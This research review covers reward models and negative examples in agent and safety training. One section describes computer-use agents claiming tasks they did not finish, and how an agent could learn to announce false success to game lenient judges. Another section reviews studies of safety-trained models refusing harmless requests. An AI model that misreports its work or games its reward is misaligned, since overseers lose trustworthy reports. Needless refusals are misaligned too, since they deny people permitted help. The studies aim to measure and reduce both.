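A computer-use agent reads screenshots and acts by clicking, typing and sometimes running commands. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges of such agents on 1,019 human-labelled attempts. In two thirds of the wrong verdicts, the judge accepted a task that the agent had not finished.

The judges relied heavily on the agent's account of its work. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the screenshots changed only 5–7%. In one case, an agent reported completing a task that required a particular command, but the command never appeared in the terminal.

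An agent could learn to exploit this by announcing success even when it had failed, just as the models in Egashira's experiments learned to write "Certainly". Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd, a pair of open reward models with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters, to judge more strictly.

They deliberately collected more failures than they needed, because open data contain few that show an agent making a real mistake. Many recorded failures happen instead because a website blocks automated visitors, the network drops or a program freezes. The instructions for the judges correctly count a permanently blocked attempt as a failure, since the agent didn't complete the task. But learning to reject an "access denied" page doesn't help a model catch an agent that fills in the wrong form and reports success.

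Sun and colleagues therefore filtered the recordings twice. During web collection, automatic rules checked every step for CAPTCHAs, login walls, access-denied pages and rate limits. The rules marked an attempt as blocked if the agent had no way around the obstacle, and kept it otherwise.

Several strong judges then scored each remaining attempt, using different numbers of screenshots. The researchers kept an attempt only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges disagreed. About 85% of attempts passed this filter. The final training set had 96,600 examples, 41% of them failures.

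Agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sun and colleagues had already found that judges tend to make mistakes on the same attempts. If all of them accept a failed attempt, it enters the training set as a success and helps preserve the leniency that the researchers want to remove.

### Fewer false successes, more false failures

In the first stage, the model learned to reproduce the judges' written reasoning and verdicts. The researchers then looked for mistakes that the fine-tuned model could correct, meaning attempts where its most likely verdict was wrong but some of its other sampled verdicts were right. They found about 3,100, mostly false successes, and included some ordinary successes so that the model would still recognise good work.

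The second stage trained the model on these attempts with GRPO. The model wrote eight verdicts for each attempt and received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format. Choosing attempts that the model judged correctly only some of the time suits GRPO, because an attempt gives no training signal when all eight rewards are equal.

The table gives the share of failures that each model accepted (false successes) and the share of successes that it rejected (false failures). The hard set contains 284 attempts, most of which the human annotators had disagreed on.

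| Model | False successes, all | False failures, all | False successes, hard set | False failures, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, before training | 40.1% | 1.1% | 85.9% | 2.3% |
| 9B, after both stages | 14.0% | 13.4% | 42.4% | 33.7% |
| 35B, before training | 25.5% | 7.6% | 63.1% | 16.3% |
| 35B, after both stages | 13.8% | 15.0% | 39.9% | 31.4% |

False failures rose in every case as false successes fell. Sun and colleagues plot the 9B model's error rates after the first stage but don't give the numbers. The plot shows that both stages made the model stricter, with reinforcement learning having the larger effect on the hard set. They report that fine-tuning produced most of the gain in accuracy. Reinforcement learning left the model's overall ability to separate successes from failures about the same, reducing false successes but increasing false failures.

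For most uses, rejecting a few more successes to avoid many false positives looks worthwhile. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attempts succeed. The untrained 9B model would reward 198 successes and 321 failures, so 38% of its rewards would go to successes. The trained model would reward 173 successes and 112 failures, raising that share to 61%. Training would therefore remove 209 false positives but cause the model to reject 25 more successes. The tradeoff is less clearly worthwhile on the hard set, where the trained model rejects a third of the successes. If an agent rarely succeeds at difficult tasks, those successes may be the attempts it most needs to learn from.

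The 9B model was also strict on three benchmarks from other groups, where it caught more failures than general-purpose open models but sometimes recognised slightly fewer successes. Sun and colleagues did not train an agent with either reward model, so it remains unknown whether an agent could learn to produce the remaining false successes. According to the 35B model's card, OS-Copilot's *OS-Shepherd-35B-A3B*, the model may still miss failures visible only in small details of the screen.

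### Three ways to make a hard negative

OS-Shepherd learned from mistakes that agents happened to make, which may not include every mistake a developer worries about. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, also made mistakes deliberately. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories from agents that use software tools, such as a search service. The bad trajectory in each pair comes from one of three sources:

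- **Natural mistakes.** Several language models attempt the same task with the same tools, and some do it badly. Natural attempts, good and bad, make up 70% of the benchmark's trajectories.
- **Rule-based edits.** A program introduces a fixed type of error, such as dropping the user's budget limit or repeating a failed tool call without changing it. These make up 8%.
- **Minimal edits.** A language model rewrites part of a high-scoring trajectory to introduce a single fault, such as following a constraint that the user has since changed. It may alter only the text that the user sees, so the tool calls and their results stay the same. These make up 22%.

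An edit can easily leave obvious traces or introduce a second error, so Wang and colleagues discarded edits that changed the user's request, accidentally contradicted a tool's output, or made the length or formatting suspicious. Language models then scored every trajectory from 1 to 5, and a separate comparison had to confirm which trajectory in each pair was better.

The pairs are difficult for existing reward models. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% across the benchmark's categories, where guessing would give 50%. The best model that returns a score instead of a written judgement averaged 69.2%, and a 27-billion-parameter model of the same type averaged 52.8%.

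The scores varied most on pairs that tested whether an agent refused unsafe requests and answered safe ones. Scoring models got 49–59% of these right, while GPT-5 got 84.8%. With only 51 such pairs, each figure could be off by several points, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Some of the errors follow patterns that an agent could exploit. Judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls over one that answered directly. They also gave credit for retrying a failed call unchanged. Some preferred a refusal that cited a missing tool over one that explained why the request was unsafe.

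Performance on these pairs seems to matter in practice. Wang and colleagues had a tool-using agent attempt each task in another benchmark four times, then used different judges to choose among the attempts. Random choice scored 49.3, and a perfect judge would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus as the judge scored 55.1, about half of the possible gain, while a Llama judge that was near chance on Plan-RewardBench scored 49.4. They suggest training reward models on pairs built this way, or training policies on them directly, as others have done with plausible but wrong reasoning. They did neither, so although the benchmark shows that reward models struggle with hard negatives, it does not show whether training on them helps.

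### When the mistake is in the label

A search for a reward model's mistakes finds disagreements between the model and a label, and sometimes the label is wrong. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong and the model judges a share $a$ of attempts correctly, whether or not their labels are right. The share of apparent mistakes that are really label errors is then

$$\frac{\varepsilon a}{\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)(1-a)}$$

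If 3% of labels are wrong and the reward model is right 90% of the time, 22% of its apparent mistakes are label errors. If its accuracy rises to 97%, half of them are. Selecting apparent mistakes for retraining therefore concentrates label errors, increasingly so as the reward model improves.

The damage from wrong labels depends on which mistakes the developer looks for. OS-Shepherd's second stage concentrated on false successes, which are attempts labelled as failures that the model had passed. If such a label is wrong, training teaches the model to reject a good attempt. Such errors may explain some of the rise in false failures, but a model that becomes stricter will also reject more good attempts, even when every label is right. Sun and colleagues inspected some cases and concluded that the false successes were hard to judge, not mislabelled, but they give no error rate for the labels.

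Their benchmark gives some idea of how common such errors are. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and senior reviewers settled the disagreements. When the researchers later re-examined 373 candidates for the hard set, they still found 18 wrong labels, or about 5%. The attempts used to train OS-Shepherd had no human labels.

Some disagreements are about what counts as a failure rather than what the agent did. Sun and colleagues count even a correct answer as a failure if the agent relied on memory instead of checking it on the computer. A developer who cared only about correct answers would call those rejections false negatives.

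The selection method gives some protection against label errors. An attempt qualified only if the model's judgment sometimes matched its label, which excludes attempts where it never did. Those should include many of the label errors, but also the model's most persistent mistakes.

REFORM can teach the reward model both false positives and false negatives because it labels each answer according to the language model that wrote it. A model trained to write good answers can still produce a bad one, especially when the search steers it towards low scores, and REFORM would add that answer to the training set as "chosen", creating a false positive. A false negative would result if the model trained on swapped labels wrote a good answer, which REFORM would label "rejected". Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini and GPT-4 to check whether the search produced suitable answers, but they trained on those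 answers without having people relabel them, and they suggest human labelling as an improvement.

Another option is to give mistakes extra weight. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) adds a second loss for pairs that a reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Training starts with the clearest errors and moves on to subtler ones, while the weight of the second loss declines so that the model doesn't overfit to noise. In the paper's tests on reducing toxic language, the resulting reward model produced a less toxic policy than one trained without the second loss.

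However, the order could make label errors worse. If a reward model is mostly right, a mislabelled pair would resemble a very clear model error, so it would come early in training, when the extra weight is highest. Patel and colleagues also prove that the added constraints leave fewer reward functions that fit the data. This helps if the labels are right, but a wrong label can exclude the correct reward function.

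The most direct protection is to have people check the apparent mistakes before training on them. Labelling and reviewing the OSReward benchmark took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per attempt. At that rate, checking all 3,100 attempts in OS-Shepherd's second stage would take about 2,400 hours. Checking a random 100 would take about 80 hours and give a rough estimate of how many of the "false successes" were actually successes.

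## Harmful examples in safety training and the refusal of harmless requests

A chatbot that refused every request would have received the best possible safety rating in the REFORM experiments. Safety training can push a model toward refusing everything, because the training data contains many harmful requests and refusal is always a safe reply to them.

Unsafe material enters language-model training in two main forms. Supervised refusal data consists of harmful requests with refusals as the target answers, so it does not include the harmful answers the model should avoid. A preference pair contains a harmful answer, marked as rejected, and a safer one, marked as chosen.

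Refusal data show a model which requests to refuse, but not which answers would be harmful. If every request about explosives in the training data is paired with a refusal, a model can fit the data by refusing whenever explosives come up, even when someone asks how miners use them. A preference pair can teach a finer distinction if the chosen answer discusses explosives safely and the rejected one gives instructions for a bomb. But if the chosen answers are all refusals, the model can still learn to avoid the topic.

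### Testing for both errors

Tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that look risky. XSTest includes questions such as "How to kill a Python program?" alongside unsafe questions with a similar structure. OR-Bench has 80,000 generated prompts, including a hard subset, and a separate set of toxic prompts. Researchers detect refusals by searching the replies for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" or by asking a language model to judge them.

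Measured refusal rates for harmless requests depend heavily on the test. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B refused 5% of the safe prompts in XSTest, 25% in OKTest and 67% in OR-Bench (apparently its hard subset).

A high refusal rate also doesn't make a model safe. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it answered toxic ones unsafely. On OR-Bench, Airavata-7B refused 41% of harmless prompts but still answered 12% of toxic ones unsafely, while both rates were below 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B. These models differ in many ways besides their safety data, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a developer adds harmful examples to one model's training.

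### How harmless wording becomes a cue

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies that question mainly with supervised refusal data. One harmful request in the paper asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real users. Most of its wording is harmless, including "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training links the whole request to a refusal, so the harmless parts can become cues for refusal too. The researchers call these cues refusal triggers.

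They extracted the triggers in three steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the harmless events in a harmful request.
2. It rewrites the request, removing the harm but keeping those events.
3. The researchers send the new request back to GPT-4o. If it doesn't answer, they repeat the extraction.

For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents becomes a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely".

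The researchers then trained models with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j \ell(x_b^j, \text{helpful answer})$$

where $x_h$ is a harmful request, $x_b$ is a harmless one, and $\ell$ is the negative log-probability of the target answer. With $\alpha = 1$, the model trains only on refusals.

An "uncensored" version of Llama-3, which rarely refuses anything, refused 4% of the triggers before training. With $\alpha = 1$ it refused all of them, but it also refused 96% of loosely related requests, so this run gives little evidence about the effect of wording. The run with $\alpha = 0.2$ gives better evidence, because the model refused 71% of the triggers but only 45% of the loosest paraphrases, such as a request to discuss how to obtain documents safely from an office.

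Some of this difference might exist without any training, since the paraphrases drop details that could sound suspicious. A second model, Llama-2, refused 22% of the triggers and 3% of the loosest paraphrases before the researchers trained it. Training with $\alpha = 0.2$ raised refusals of the triggers by 45 percentage points and of the loosest paraphrases by 29, so closeness to the harmful examples still affected refusals.

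Xue and colleagues also found that, in the model's internal representations, the ordinary chat requests it refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the paraphrase results.

### Adding matched harmless examples

Developers usually limit over-refusal by also training on harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 such examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, with 248 based on the triggers. Each of the 248 resembles a harmful example in the training data but has a helpful answer.

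The table gives the percentage of requests that the model refused on four harmless test sets and the percentage that it did not refuse on two sets of harmful requests. Koala contains ordinary chat requests and GSM8K contains school maths problems. The reinforcement learning runs used a rule-based reward for safety.

| Model and training | Koala refused | JailbreakBench harmless set refused | GSM8K refused | OR-Bench hard refused | SORRY-Bench harmful not refused | HEx-PHI harmful not refused |
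|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, before training | 5.0 | 10 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| Supervised, with Alpaca | 57.2 | 96 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Supervised, with matched examples | 21.1 | 56 | 1.0 | 59.2 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, with Alpaca | 6.7 | 67 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, with matched examples | 4.4 | 18 | 0.0 | 57.1 | 25.3 | 9.7 |
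| Qwen2.5, before training | 3.3 | 6 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 90.7 | 87.9 |
| Supervised, with Alpaca | 43.3 | 90 | 30.4 | 99.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Supervised, with matched examples | 15.0 | 75 | 0.0 | 51.6 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Training on the matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, but the models also refused fewer harmful requests. In the supervised runs, the models still refused harmless requests much more often than before training on most test sets, although the paper's text says these refusals fell below their pre-training level. The models still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench prompts.

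The supervised runs with Alpaca are a weak comparison. A model that refuses 96% of school maths problems seems to have learned to refuse almost by default, and nearly any change to its data might help. In the reinforcement learning runs, which don't have this problem, matched examples cut refusals on JailbreakBench's harmless set from 67% to 18%, but the model failed to refuse three times as many SORRY-Bench requests.

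Another comparison gives better evidence that the matching itself matters. Replacing the triggers in the supervised training data with looser paraphrases raised Llama-3's refusal rate on the Koala requests from 21% to 55–60%. The share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests it failed to refuse fell slightly, from 8% to 3–4%.

The figures for harmful requests may overstate the danger. The researchers searched for refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a failure, even if it steered the user towards something safe instead of giving dangerous instructions. Matched examples might make these safe replies more common.

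### Why updates on harmful requests spread

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, examined training updates to find the cause of over-refusal. For each training example, the gradient gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters. If two examples have similar gradients, an update that makes one example's target answer more likely usually makes the other's more likely too.

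Refusals are repetitive, so training examples that pair harmful requests with refusals tend to have similar gradients, and their updates add up. The researchers compared these gradients with two others for each harmless request that resembled a harmful one: the gradient for the correct, helpful answer and the gradient for a refusal that was not in the training data. The gradients from harmful requests were more similar to the one for the refusal. Learning to refuse harmful requests can therefore make a model refuse similar harmless ones, even when its training data contain the right answers to them.

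To express this as a formula, let the margin $m$ measure how strongly the model prefers refusing a harmless request $x$ to answering it:

$$m(\theta) = \log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p_\theta(\text{helpful answer} \mid x)$$

If $\bar g$ is the combined gradient from the harmful examples and $\eta$ is a small step size, an update on those examples changes the margin by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\text{refusal}} - g_{\text{helpful}},\ \bar g\rangle$$

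The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two gradients point the same way. Suppose the inner product with $\bar g$ is 5 for the refusal and 2 for the helpful answer, and the step size is 0.01. Each update then raises the margin by 0.03. If nothing else changed, 100 updates would multiply the ratio of the refusal's probability to the helpful answer's by about 20.

The formula holds for any two answers, so it doesn't prove that safety training causes over-refusal. Whether safety training has this effect depends on the measured gradients, which Chen and colleagues plot for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

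They also found that harmful requests and harmless look-alikes were visibly separate at one of the model's middle layers but overlapped more in later ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a similar overlap in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representations to tell malicious requests from ordinary ones. The classifiers did this well but tended to label harmless look-alikes as malicious.

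### Changing the updates

The repair in Chen and colleagues, called GOAL, has two parts. It first finds the ten directions that capture most of the gradients from harmful examples. When it trains on a harmless look-alike, it removes the part of the gradient $g$ that lies in those directions:

$$\tilde g = g - VV^{\top} g$$

where the columns of $V$ are the ten directions. The second part is an additional loss that pushes the model's representations of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes apart.

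GOAL changes only the updates that teach helpful answers. It leaves the updates on harmful examples unchanged because weakening them could make the model less safe. Those updates cause the effect described by the formula for $\Delta m$, so GOAL doesn't remove that effect, and its success would not by itself confirm the explanation.

All the training was supervised. The 500 examples consisted of 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests and 100 harmless look-alikes with helpful answers. In the table, "refused" is the share of harmless requests the model did not answer, and "unsafe" is the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply. The last column combines four safety benchmarks.

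| Model and training | XSTest refused | OR-Bench hard refused | OKTest refused | JailbreakBench unsafe | Four safety sets unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, before training | 20.0% | 73.5% | 24.0% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary supervised training | 10.2% | 34.0% | 7.7% | 4% | 2.1% |
| GOAL | 4.9% | 23.0% | 3.0% | 4% | 1.4% |
| Gemma-7B, before training | 30.2% | 37.8% | 36.0% | 10% | 2.5% |
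| Ordinary supervised training | 19.1% | 41.9% | 25.3% | 4% | 2.3% |
| GOAL | 8.0% | 29.9% | 12.7% | 3% | 1.2% |

For Llama-2, most of the drop in refusals came from the training data. Ordinary training on data of the same kind, including harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, lowered refusals on the hard OR-Bench prompts by about 40 points, and GOAL lowered them by another 11. Changing the gradients alone brought the refusal rate to 28%, and separating the representations alone brought it to 31%. GOAL made a larger difference for Gemma, where ordinary training slightly increased refusals on the same prompts.

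These models had already been through safety training, and every retrained version was trained on some harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The experiment therefore tests ways of reducing over-refusal, not how much of it the harmful examples caused. The harmless prompts came from the same collections as some of the tests, including XSTest and OR-Bench, although the researchers kept the test prompts out of the training data. OKTest was not a source of training data, so its results are better evidence that the improvement carries over to new prompts.

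### Harmful answers as rejected responses

With preference pairs, the effect depends on where the rejected answers come from. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) compared two sources in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*. They first used supervised examples to teach a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to reason about written safety rules before answering, then trained it further with DPO.

In ordinary sampling, the model writes several answers to a harmful prompt and a safety classifier ranks them. The safest becomes the chosen answer and the least safe becomes the rejected one. But the model had already learned to answer safely, so even the rejected answers mostly followed the rules.

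To get worse answers from the first model, the researchers trained a second model to write misleading beliefs and placed these before the prompt. They used the resulting answers, which contained flawed reasoning and rule violations, as the rejected answers. The first model wrote the chosen answers without the misleading text.

Before DPO, the model refused 8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Training with the deliberately bad answers raised this to 19%, while ordinary sampling raised it to as much as 48%. The deliberately bad answers cut unsafe replies to real users' harmful prompts from 14% to 6%. Ordinary sampling brought the share of safe replies to 100%, but a model that refuses nearly half of a test's harmless prompts has little practical use.

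Kumarage and colleagues attribute the refusals to overfitting. A likely reason is that when both answers are acceptable, they may differ mainly in how cautious they sound, so DPO rewards extra caution. The comparison covers only one model, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected answers, because ordinary sampling also used the safest of several answers as the chosen one.

The result casts doubt on recommendations based on safety scores alone. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources of preference pairs on six models. Jailbreak attacks succeeded least often when each model wrote both answers itself and a reward model ranked them. Pairing GPT-4o's answers with the model's own gave some of the worst results, probably because the model learned to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of learning what was safe. But a model that refused every request would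 also have resisted every attack, and the best-scoring method closely resembles the ordinary sampling that led to so many refusals in the Mistral model.

The labels also matter. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, trained Gemma-4-12B with DPO on 443 pairs of answers, using two sets of labels. For one set, a language model judged each answer directly. For the other, it recorded facts such as the topic and whether the user wanted a specific method, and fixed rules turned them into a preference. Both answers in a pair shared the same facts about the request.

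The rule-based labels and the judge's labels disagreed on 93 pairs. The model refused 45.2% of the hard OR-Bench prompts before training, 45.6% after training with the judge's labels, and 40.5% after training with the rule-based labels. It refused about 85% of toxic prompts after training with either set. Most of the rule-based labels rank a helpful answer above an unjustified refusal, so the negative example is usually the refusal. The difference in over-refusal was consistent across five training runs, but the researchers had selected the pairs using an earlier version of their own rules, which may have favoured their method.

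Marking harmful answers as rejected doesn't guarantee that a model will stop giving them. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small Portuguese-language model kept complying with harmful requests after three attempts at DPO, including one that used its own harmful answers as the rejected ones.

### What reward models prefer

A reward model that favours refusals would pass this preference on to any policy trained with its scores. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reward models and a GPT-4o judge for this preference. Each scored five kinds of reply: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related help, a vague partial answer and a full answer. The users' requests came with no stated motive, a harmless one or a malicious one.

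For requests that sounded harmless, most of the reward models ranked full and partial answers highest when the motive was harmless, and refusals highest when it was malicious. For requests that sounded harmful, two models ranked the full answer first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. The results show that the choice of reward model could change how often a policy refuses, but they don't show a general preference for refusal.

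Of the four kinds of reply that stopped short of a full answer, reward models often scored partial answers lowest, although 480 participants in a separate part of the study liked them best. This is weaker evidence of over-caution than it seems, because the partial answers were deliberately vague and a reward model might reasonably give them low scores for being unhelpful. The participants also preferred full answers even when playing a malicious user, so it would not be safe to train a model on their preferences.

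On Plan-RewardBench, reward models that return a score were little better than chance at judging when tool-using agents should refuse.

### Separate scores for help and harm

A single score has to balance helpfulness against harm, and the balance may be wrong for borderline requests. In 2023, Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced *Safe RLHF*, which uses a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm. People judged the two qualities separately. The policy then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost within a limit, here set to zero:

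$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le 0$$

The cost model learns from comparisons and from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The labels give zero a meaning it lacks in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because safe answers should score below zero and unsafe ones above it. Once the average cost is within the limit, the policy gains nothing from extra caution, and an unnecessary refusal usually lowers its helpfulness reward. But if the cost model scores harmless answers on sensitive topics above zero, the limit can still push the policy towards refusing those requests.

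Later methods, such as Rule-Based Rewards (2024) and safe-completion training (2025), divide the reward differently and build written rules into training. But Lyu and Rahmani point out that a language model still determines whether an answer satisfies each rule.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, use reinforcement learning to reward a policy for helpfulness on harmless requests. On harmful requests, they give one reward for a safe final answer and another for considering harmful possibilities in private reasoning. The reasoning reward is meant to help the policy work out whether an ambiguous request is dangerous.

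When they applied the sum of these two rewards to the whole response, the reasoning became steadily more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless requests and made the answers to them less helpful. Training became stable when they rewarded the reasoning and the final answer separately. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among the open models of its size and class that they tested.

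This reward depends on correctly sorting the training requests into harmful and harmless. If a harmless request is labeled harmful, a helpful answer gets no credit for being helpful. A refusal then scores at least as well, and the policy learns to refuse a request it should have answered.

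## Wrong answers as rejected examples in preference training

A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, so maths answers are easier to label as good or bad than borderline refusals are. But a solution with a correct answer can contain faulty steps, and a mostly sound solution can end in a wrong answer, so a policy trained directly on these labels can learn the faulty steps and unlearn the sound ones.

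### Finding the step that went wrong

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied both problems in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new questions and solutions in the style of GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset, then trained 7-billion-parameter models on up to 128,000 of these examples.

The usual method is to train a model to imitate only correct solutions. The researchers found that correct solutions written by the trained model itself worked as well as twice as much data from the larger models. But when they added more of these solutions to the same problems, the improvement stopped, and on GSM8K the error rate rose.

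They blamed wrong or irrelevant steps in solutions that still reached the correct answer. A model that imitates such a solution learns to associate the bad step with the good one that follows it, and this association fails on new problems. To test this, they inserted bad steps into solutions that still ended correctly. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had generated the data.

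Wrong solutions help to locate bad steps. Suppose the model finishes a wrong solution many times, starting from different points in it. If $Q_i$ is the chance of reaching the right answer after step $i$, the advantage of that step is

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

If 60% of completions from step 2 succeed but only 5% from step 3 do, step 3 has an advantage of −0.55 and is probably the mistake. Setlur and colleagues cut off each wrong solution just after such a step and used the shortened version as the rejected answer in DPO, with a correct solution as the chosen one.

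This per-step DPO performed as well as imitation of correct solutions did with eight times as much synthetic data. It also improved accuracy by more than 6% for the model that had learned from the inserted bad steps. Ordinary DPO, which paired whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones, did no better than imitation. The eightfold saving applies to the number of problems rather than to computing, because locating each mistake requires many extra completions. The method also needs a suitable starting model. In a small graph puzzle, it failed to improve a model that had already memorised its training data, because the model's completions gave misleading estimates of $Q$.

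### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

Pairing whole answers can also fail because of the way DPO changes probabilities. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r|x)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_r) - \hat r_\theta(y_c)\big)$$

where $\hat r_\theta(y)$ is the answer's DPO score, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient, so the first term in the brackets pushes the chosen answer up and the second pushes the rejected answer down. The weight $w$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the chosen answer pulls ahead. If its score is 2 points higher, $w$ is 0.12.

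Preference training pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and both pushes act on the same parameters. If the two answers have much in common, lowering the rejected answer's probability can also lower the chosen answer's. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answers' probability during such training.

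A small example shows how it happens. Suppose a model can answer "No", "Never" or "Yes", and training teaches it to prefer "No" to "Never". The model gives each word a raw score, the inner product of the word's vector and the model's internal state. In this example the first number in each vector represents disagreement and the second represents emphasis. If only the internal state changes, the steepest way to favour "No" over "Never" is to move it along the difference between their vectors, (2, 0) − (3, 1) = (−1, −1). A step half that long has these effects:

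| Answer | Vector | Change in raw score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 0) | −1 | 60% | 41% |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 1) | −2 | 30% | 8% |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | +1 | 10% | 51% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644 because the probability of the rejected answer, "Never", fell by a larger factor than that of the preferred answer, "No". But the model now usually answers "Yes". "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so the update made the model less likely to disagree.

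Razin and colleagues found the same effect in real models. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. Displacement can be harmless. When they trained the model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.96 to 0.27, but variants such as "yes" took its place.

For longer answers, they predict displacement from the model's internal representations. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of these representations over the words of the chosen and rejected answers, the similarity score is

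$$\langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

A high score means the pair is likely to lower the chosen answer's probability. In one safety experiment, DPO training meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a loss for imitating the chosen answers.

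*Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that the logarithms in the loss make the problem worse. Cutting a rejected answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the loss as much as raising a chosen answer's from 0.4 to 0.8, so training may mostly suppress rejected answers. If both probabilities fall, answers that are not in the data must become more likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen answers also lose probability on test data.

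### Training a model to be convincingly wrong

The choice of wrong answers also matters. A model learns little about mathematics from an answer that is wrong because it breaks off halfway. For *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a separate model to write plausible solutions with wrong answers.

They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used GRPO with the usual reward reversed:

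$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r\, r_{\text{quality}} + \lambda_c\, r_{\text{reasoning}} & \text{if the format is right and the answer is wrong} \\ \lambda_c\, r_{\text{reasoning}} & \text{if the format and the answer are right} \\ -1 & \text{if the format is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The quality score comes from a reward model trained to prefer correct solutions, so the generator gets the most reward when that model rates a wrong solution highly. A language-model judge gives the reasoning score, based on relevance, consistency, instruction-following and fluency. The formatting penalty discourages the generator from producing a "wrong" solution by just leaving out the answer.

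The resulting solutions are hard to recognize as wrong. In one example, the reward model scored a plausible wrong solution at 3.34, a correct one at 3.21 and an ordinary wrong one at −3.13. Ordinary wrong solutions mostly contained logical errors, while the plausible ones more often relied on a false fact or a misapplied theorem.

The researchers then used DPO on three models already trained with reinforcement learning. The chosen answers were each model's own correct solutions. The table gives the mean of seven benchmark scores, five in maths and two in other subjects. It differs from the published averages, which divide the sum by eight instead of seven.

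| Rejected answers used in DPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Answers from a generator trained with a language-model judge | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| Plausible wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Using plausible wrong answers as rejected examples gave higher scores than using ordinary ones on all three models, but only 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than no DPO. The 2.03% improvement in the paper's abstract doesn't follow from these scores. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on four benchmarks and got worse on three, and its 3.7-point gain on the AIME 2024 competition amounts to about one problem out of 30. Ordinary wrong answers made every model worse, which is a stronger result than the small gain from plausible ones.

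Answers labelled as rejected also have to be wrong. Di and colleagues tested a version of their method that didn't require the generator's answers to be wrong, so some correct solutions could be labelled as rejected. DPO on those pairs lowered the original Qwen model's average on the maths benchmarks from 33.3 to 27.0, while the full method raised it to 34.5.

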